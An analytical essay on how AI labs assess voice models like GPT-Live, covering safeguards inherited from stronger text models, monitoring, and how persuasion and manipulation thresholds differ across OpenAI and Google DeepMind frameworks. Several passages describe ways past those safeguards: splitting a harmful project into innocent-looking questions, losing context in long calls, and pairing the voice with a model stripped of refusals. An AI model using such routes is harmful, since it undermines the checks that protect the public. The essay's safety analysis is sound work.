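- **Biology and chemistry:** When GPT-Live passes a question to a stronger model, that model's safeguards apply. Automated monitors can also end a conversation that seems harmful, and OpenAI can act against the user.
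- **Cybersecurity:** The stronger model's safeguards apply here too. The voice models can't run code and have little access to tools of their own. OpenAI promised to review its safeguards before giving them more tools.
- **AI self-improvement:** OpenAI ran no tests, because both voice models did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence.

Skipping the self-improvement tests seems reasonable, because if a stronger model is below the high level, a weaker one should be too. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-Live doesn't give GPT-5.5's self-improvement rating, but it was presumably below high, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three models in the next family reached that level.

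The condition "without delegation" is more important, because people who use GPT-Live in ChatGPT get delegation. OpenAI's capability judgement covers the voice model alone, while its safety scores cover the models with delegation. We therefore know that the voice model alone isn't highly dangerous and that the whole system usually refuses harmful requests in eight categories, but OpenAI didn't give the whole system its own capability rating.

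A voice product that relies on a stronger model can't have a lower risk rating than that model, unless some capability is lost between the stronger model and the voice model. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as high in both biological and cyber risk, and Willison quotes its promise to keep updating the model behind GPT-Live. A voice product can therefore become more capable, and potentially more dangerous, without any change to the voice model that OpenAI assessed.

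If GPT-5.6 can help someone plan a cyberattack, it can do so in text, so voice isn't necessarily the source of that danger. Any risk that voice adds depends on whether GPT-5.6's safeguards work equally well when requests come through a voice model.

### What can go wrong between the two models?

OpenAI's argument that GPT-Live inherits safeguards is fairly convincing. The stronger model refuses or answers according to its own training, whether the request began as speech or text. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date", and all of GPT-5.5's answers pass through them before the voice model speaks. Monitoring the conversation adds another check.

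Several checks are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose the voice model fails to stop 3% of harmful requests and the text model fails to stop 5%. If the failures are independent, only 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15% get past both. If every request that gets past the voice model also gets past the text model, 3% get past both. OpenAI used the same infrastructure to train GPT-Live and its flagship models to respond safely, so their weaknesses probably overlap.

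The stronger text model also needs enough of the conversation to judge what the user wants. For example, a caller might spend ten minutes describing a grudge against a neighbour and then ask which garden chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the text model receives only that last question, it may treat it as a sensible query about household safety, even though the whole conversation gives good reason for suspicion. A caller could also split a harmful project into questions that each seem innocent, and leave the voice model to combine the answers.

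In ChatGPT, the two models share the conversation's context, which makes this kind of failure less likely. They probably don't share everything, since a transcript omits tone. In long calls, OpenAI shortens the context and switches to a fresh copy of the voice model. The shortened context could leave out an early remark that would have made a later request look suspicious, though OpenAI hasn't reported that this happens.

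Developers have more control over what the second model receives. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026 and let them choose the text model, the tools and the software that connects the models. Its example code links the voice model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The application itself passes the context to Codex, which answers in "two short spoken sentences". Codex can read files but not change them in this example, though a developer could give it wider permissions. The voice model's inability to run code would then offer no protection, because Codex could run it instead.

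### A voice for a model at the critical level

GPT-6 Astra is one of the text models that OpenAI suggests for this purpose. Nine days before the developer release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the company's critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended targets, without human direction.

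A voice model that couldn't plausibly reach the high level can therefore read out answers from a text model that has reached the critical one. Both ratings can be correct, but we can infer almost nothing about the combined system from the lower one. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-Live two months before this pairing, and the launch announcement for developers doesn't mention a new assessment of the combined system. OpenAI may have carried one out without publishing it.

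The critical rating also changes which evidence we need. GPT-4o's voice was safe in preparedness terms because the model couldn't do very dangerous things. Astra can, so its release depends on safeguards against misuse. Text tests measure a model's capabilities well, but they can't show how well its safeguards handle accents, noise, interruptions and a second model rephrasing the request.

The best protection is to monitor what the text model does, however the request arrives. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions in all agentic uses inside the company, and could interrupt risky activity. If similar monitoring covers the version that developers use, an attempt to break into a bank's computers should trigger it whether the user typed or spoke the instruction. Such monitoring would work less well for biology, where a few spoken sentences of advice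 could be harmful even if the model did nothing suspicious.

OpenAI could measure the remaining risk directly by typing a set of harmful requests to Astra, speaking the same requests to GPT-Live-1 paired with Astra, and repeating the spoken version with background noise and interruptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe responses from 97% to 95%, it would need about 1,500 requests in each group, possibly fewer because every group uses the same requests. This would cost much less than a persuasion experiment, which needs thousands of human participants.

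Developers can also pair GPT-Live-1 with a text model from another company, and the safeguards it inherits then depend on that company. Someone might remove the refusals from an openly available model and use that. They could already get dangerous answers from the model by typing, so GPT-Live-1 wouldn't give them new knowledge. It would give the model a natural voice and a telephone line, which are more useful for deceiving a help desk than for building a weapon.

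## Do safety frameworks still count persuasion by voice?

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, such as talking a help desk into resetting a password, as a preparedness risk. It removed the category in April 2025, eight months after it published the results of GPT-4o's voice test. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category for manipulation that September. Neither company has a separate threshold for speech.

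### What OpenAI changed

The second version of the rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
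- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm is large enough to meet the definition above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI decided that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. It writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but doesn't say which criteria they fail. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

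OpenAI now relies on other measures. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence campaigns. OpenAI also helps steer C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

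Most of these measures govern how people use a model and don't show how persuasive it is. OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive capabilities, but it no longer commits to testing them before release.

Records of where media came from are also poorly suited to voice. They could help a journalist check a suspicious recording of a politician, but someone who answers the phone has no file to inspect. If an AI caller says it is an AI, the listener already knows where the voice came from. Researchers haven't found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, at least in text.

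The 2025 version also dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said played no practical part in its preparedness work. On the new scale, GPT-4o's low rating for voice and medium rating for text would both be below high. So even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a category, its ratings would no longer show a difference of that size between speech and text.

### Is the 2025 version still in force?

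OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force, although the company plans to replace it. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. It doesn't appear to have published a successor since.

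The rewrite may not bring persuasion back. OpenAI's August announcement is about monitoring, aligning and securing powerful models, especially during training, and doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, one of the measures meant to address persuasion in place of the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

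OpenAI assessed GPT-Live under the 2025 framework, so its finding that the voice models couldn't plausibly reach the high level without delegation doesn't cover persuasion. GPT-Live could be far more persuasive than GPT-4o and still receive the same assessment.

OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live for scams and manipulation. Such tests can show whether a model complies with a request to deceive someone, but not how many listeners it would convince.

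### Is persuasion too slow to count?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examined the change in his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* soon after OpenAI announced it. He could find only one criterion that might technically justify removing persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI's remark about society fits this explanation. If a chatbot spreads a misleading argument about immigration, journalists and political opponents have months to answer it, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. Some of the experiments support this view. Most of the effect of GPT-4o's voice faded within a week, and eight weeks of covert persuasion in text barely changed people's opinions.

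Mowshowitz objects that the people who would have to reverse the harm can themselves be persuaded. If a model convinces them that there is no problem, they won't organise a response. An extremely persuasive model might even convince its testers that it isn't persuasive.

This objection is a good reason not to ignore the critical level of the 2023 framework, at which a model can get almost anyone to act against their own interest. It applies less well to the models researchers have tested so far. The text-based AI that beat champion debaters moved opinions by about 14 points out of 100, so plenty of people would still be able to notice a problem and object.

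But OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for future models. It tracked biological risk in 2024 even though it rated GPT-4o low in that category, so the modest abilities of current models aren't a good reason to stop tracking persuasion.

Harm from persuasion can also be irremediable even when the persuasive effect is brief. An effect that fades within a month can still decide an election held the next day, and the result stands even if some voters later change their minds back.

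### Would persuasion meet the other criteria?

OpenAI's severity requirement seems a bigger obstacle to counting persuasion than its speed requirement. A manipulated election needn't kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so under OpenAI's definition it would count as severe only if it led to something like a war or an economic collapse.

Several critics object to this narrow scope more than to the way OpenAI applied its criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a researcher at the Brookings Institution and other think tanks, who warns that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people under authoritarian governments. Talking a child into self-harm is terrible, but a voice model would have to do it on a huge scale to come close to harming thousands of people.

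However, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, whose path to severe harm is also indirect, because rapid progress could have severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict". By that standard, a model able to change the politics of a whole country, which was roughly the high level for persuasion in 2023, should arguably qualify too.

Whether persuasion by voice is net new depends on how persuasive the voice is. A million ten-minute calls would cost about $1.2 million with human callers on the US federal minimum wage, compared with $500,000 for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, before other expenses in both cases. A well-funded campaign could have paid for the human callers in 2021, so a machine that only matches them adds speed and secrecy but doesn't save much money. A voice as persuasive as a champion debater would be net new, because nobody could have hired enough champion debaters to make a million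 calls.

Persuasion can be measured, but finding a test that closely tracks severe harm is much harder. OpenAI measured the effect of GPT-4o's voice before anyone had used it to run a campaign, and later text experiments measured differences between persuaders to within about 2 points. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a company that tested only short, overt conversations would badly overestimate the danger of covert persuasion.

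An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name, defended the removal partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher also called the risk more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk of a model helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can do good, too. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A company can't remove a model's ability to persuade without making it worse at explaining things.

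However, this doesn't set persuasion apart as much as it seems to, because OpenAI tracks knowledge of biology, which can also be used to cure diseases.

A more practical reason is that persuasion tests need human participants, while OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a company would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between speech and text. With separate speech, text and control groups for each of four topics, it would need almost 19,000 people. A company could reasonably do this once a year, but not for every update.

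OpenAI therefore had fairly good reasons to stop treating ordinary persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It had much weaker reasons to drop the highest levels, because a model that can get almost anyone to do almost anything could probably cause severe harm in several ways.

### Why not keep studying it?

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI works on ways to measure them, reviews them periodically and publishes summaries where it can. Nuclear and radiological risks moved to this list, and Mowshowitz complains that persuasion wasn't even included there.

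This is the most convincing criticism of the change. OpenAI doesn't track persuasion because it doesn't meet the criteria, but none of the research categories meet them either. A risk that is hard to measure and has an uncertain path to severe harm seems well suited to a list meant for further research.

Part of the old category is still on that list. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including successful "social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access, as in the help-desk call. A test of long-range autonomy could therefore include a phone call, although OpenAI doesn't say it should.

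The timing also drew criticism. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue.

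Persuasion was GPT-4o's highest-rated risk in 2024, so Bogen's concern has some basis. But OpenAI didn't need to remove the category to release GPT-4o, because the old framework allowed the release of models rated medium and GPT-4o had already been available for almost a year. The change matters more for later models. An AI that beats world-champion debaters in text would be well above the level of persuasion in the op-ed that OpenAI used to illustrate medium risk, and a published rating would have shown whether the company considered the risk high.

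### How does Google DeepMind's threshold work?

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework on 22 September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026.

A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specific high-stakes situations. The change must also be large enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

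OpenAI's 2023 levels compared a model with human persuaders, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the model's effect on people. A voice model that outperformed every human in an experiment about toothpaste could still be far below DeepMind's threshold, while a model that persuaded slightly less well than a human might reach it by convincing millions of people to give up a necessary medicine.

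The threshold also fits long-term use of a voice assistant better than OpenAI's 2024 test did, because it covers behaviour as well as beliefs and includes effects that build up over several conversations.

However, the threshold contains no numbers, so two people could disagree about whether a 5-point change in opinion was substantial. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a lot. In April 2026, the company introduced lower levels for some other risks, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It didn't add one for manipulation.

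Google DeepMind can release a model that reaches the threshold only after judging the remaining risk acceptable and supporting that judgement with a written safety case. The company also recommends protecting such a model against theft, but not with very costly measures. It reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

These considerations are almost the same as those that seem to have led OpenAI to remove persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind used them to decide how much security a manipulative model needs, but it still checks whether its models are manipulative. DeepMind's approach seems better, because society can prepare its defences more easily if someone measures the danger in advance.

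### Would adding a voice trigger a new test?

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. For later versions, it checks whether the model's capabilities have changed enough to need another full assessment. Modality is one of the characteristics it considers, along with size, origins and scores on general benchmarks.

If Google gave an existing text model the ability to speak, the new modality would therefore be a reason to look at manipulation again. But Google might still not test spoken conversations, because it could decide that the change was too small to matter or repeat its tests in text.

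OpenAI's framework similarly applies again when significant new features make an earlier report on a model's capabilities out of date. OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, so a new voice could lead it to reassess biological or cyber risk under this rule, but not persuasion.

### Nine studies of manipulation

Google DeepMind has published more research on manipulation since it set the threshold. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India.

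The researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned each person to an AI explicitly told to manipulate, an AI without that explicit instruction, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, tested people's behaviour and explained the experiment to them. People made simulated investments in the finance studies and chose between dietary supplements in the health studies.

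The AI was least effective at manipulating people about health. King gives no effect sizes for the separate topics, so it isn't clear how much better it did on finance. But success on one topic didn't predict success on another. OpenAI's result for GPT-4o's voice concerned only party preference, so we may learn little from it about how well the same voice could persuade people to make a bad investment.

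The studies also distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. Models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. King reports that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harm, but says this needs more research.

Google DeepMind bases its tests of its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. King refers readers to a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro's results.

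The company defines manipulation more narrowly than OpenAI defined persuasion. It separates rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. An AI that uses 37 accurate claims to change someone's mind about a tax is persuading, while one that frightens someone into a bad investment is manipulating, even if it changes fewer minds.

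Speech makes it harder to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. A confident tone can make a product more attractive without adding any fact about it, which looks more like exploiting a cognitive weakness than like rational persuasion. But people also expect a speaker to sound interested, and a flat voice isn't obviously more honest. Setting a threshold for manipulation by voice would require deciding which tones are acceptable.

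It would also need a different way of counting manipulative tactics. In the nine studies, researchers counted them in transcripts, which works for typed conversations, but a transcript of speech would leave out a threatening or pleading tone. Researchers would have to listen to the recordings or use a model that reliably recognises tone, and the voice models tested in early 2026 often failed to recognise it.

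King says that Google DeepMind will next investigate how "audio, video, and image inputs" affect manipulation. If "inputs" means only what the model receives, the company would test whether a model manipulates people better when it can hear them. A full test of voice would also have to vary whether the model speaks, which few experiments have done.

Even then, the new studies would have to be large. If the researchers had split 10,000 people evenly across nine studies with three groups each, each group would have had about 370 people. A study with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 points if the standard deviation is 20. It would probably miss a voice effect of 1 or 2 points.

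### Manipulation returns through European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025, while the code was still a draft, some members of the European Parliament worried that its treatment of persuasion had weakened. They were concerned that the latest draft no longer required companies to test for disinformation and threats to democracy, only to consider doing so.

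OpenAI nevertheless lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The other three systemic risks are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the framework, harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

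OpenAI again lists a form of persuasion among its models' serious risks, a year after removing it from the Preparedness Framework. That framework still applies alongside the new document. OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document as applying that approach to specific legal duties.

The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The AI-assisted fraud that the FBI recorded in 2025 totaled nearly $1 billion, but it consisted of thousands of separate cases, so it would hardly count as one incident.

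OpenAI has no capability tiers for manipulation, whereas it has defined three for each of the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe their harms would be. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. In these passages, it doesn't mention speech or promise to test modalities separately.

Unlike a laboratory test, monitoring can reveal who is misusing a model, such as a foreign government that has started phoning voters. But monitoring has no control group, so OpenAI might discover that someone had used its voice model to make a million political calls and still not know whether the calls had changed 1,000 votes or 100,000. It would also find out only after the calls had begun.

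A company could combine the two by measuring a voice model's persuasive effect before release and then watching for campaigns that use the model. The test results would help the company decide how closely to watch and how urgently to respond.

OpenAI released GPT-Live six weeks after publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, and the model's safety report contains no rating for harmful manipulation. The 2024 test of GPT-4o therefore seems to be OpenAI's only published measurement of a voice model's persuasiveness.
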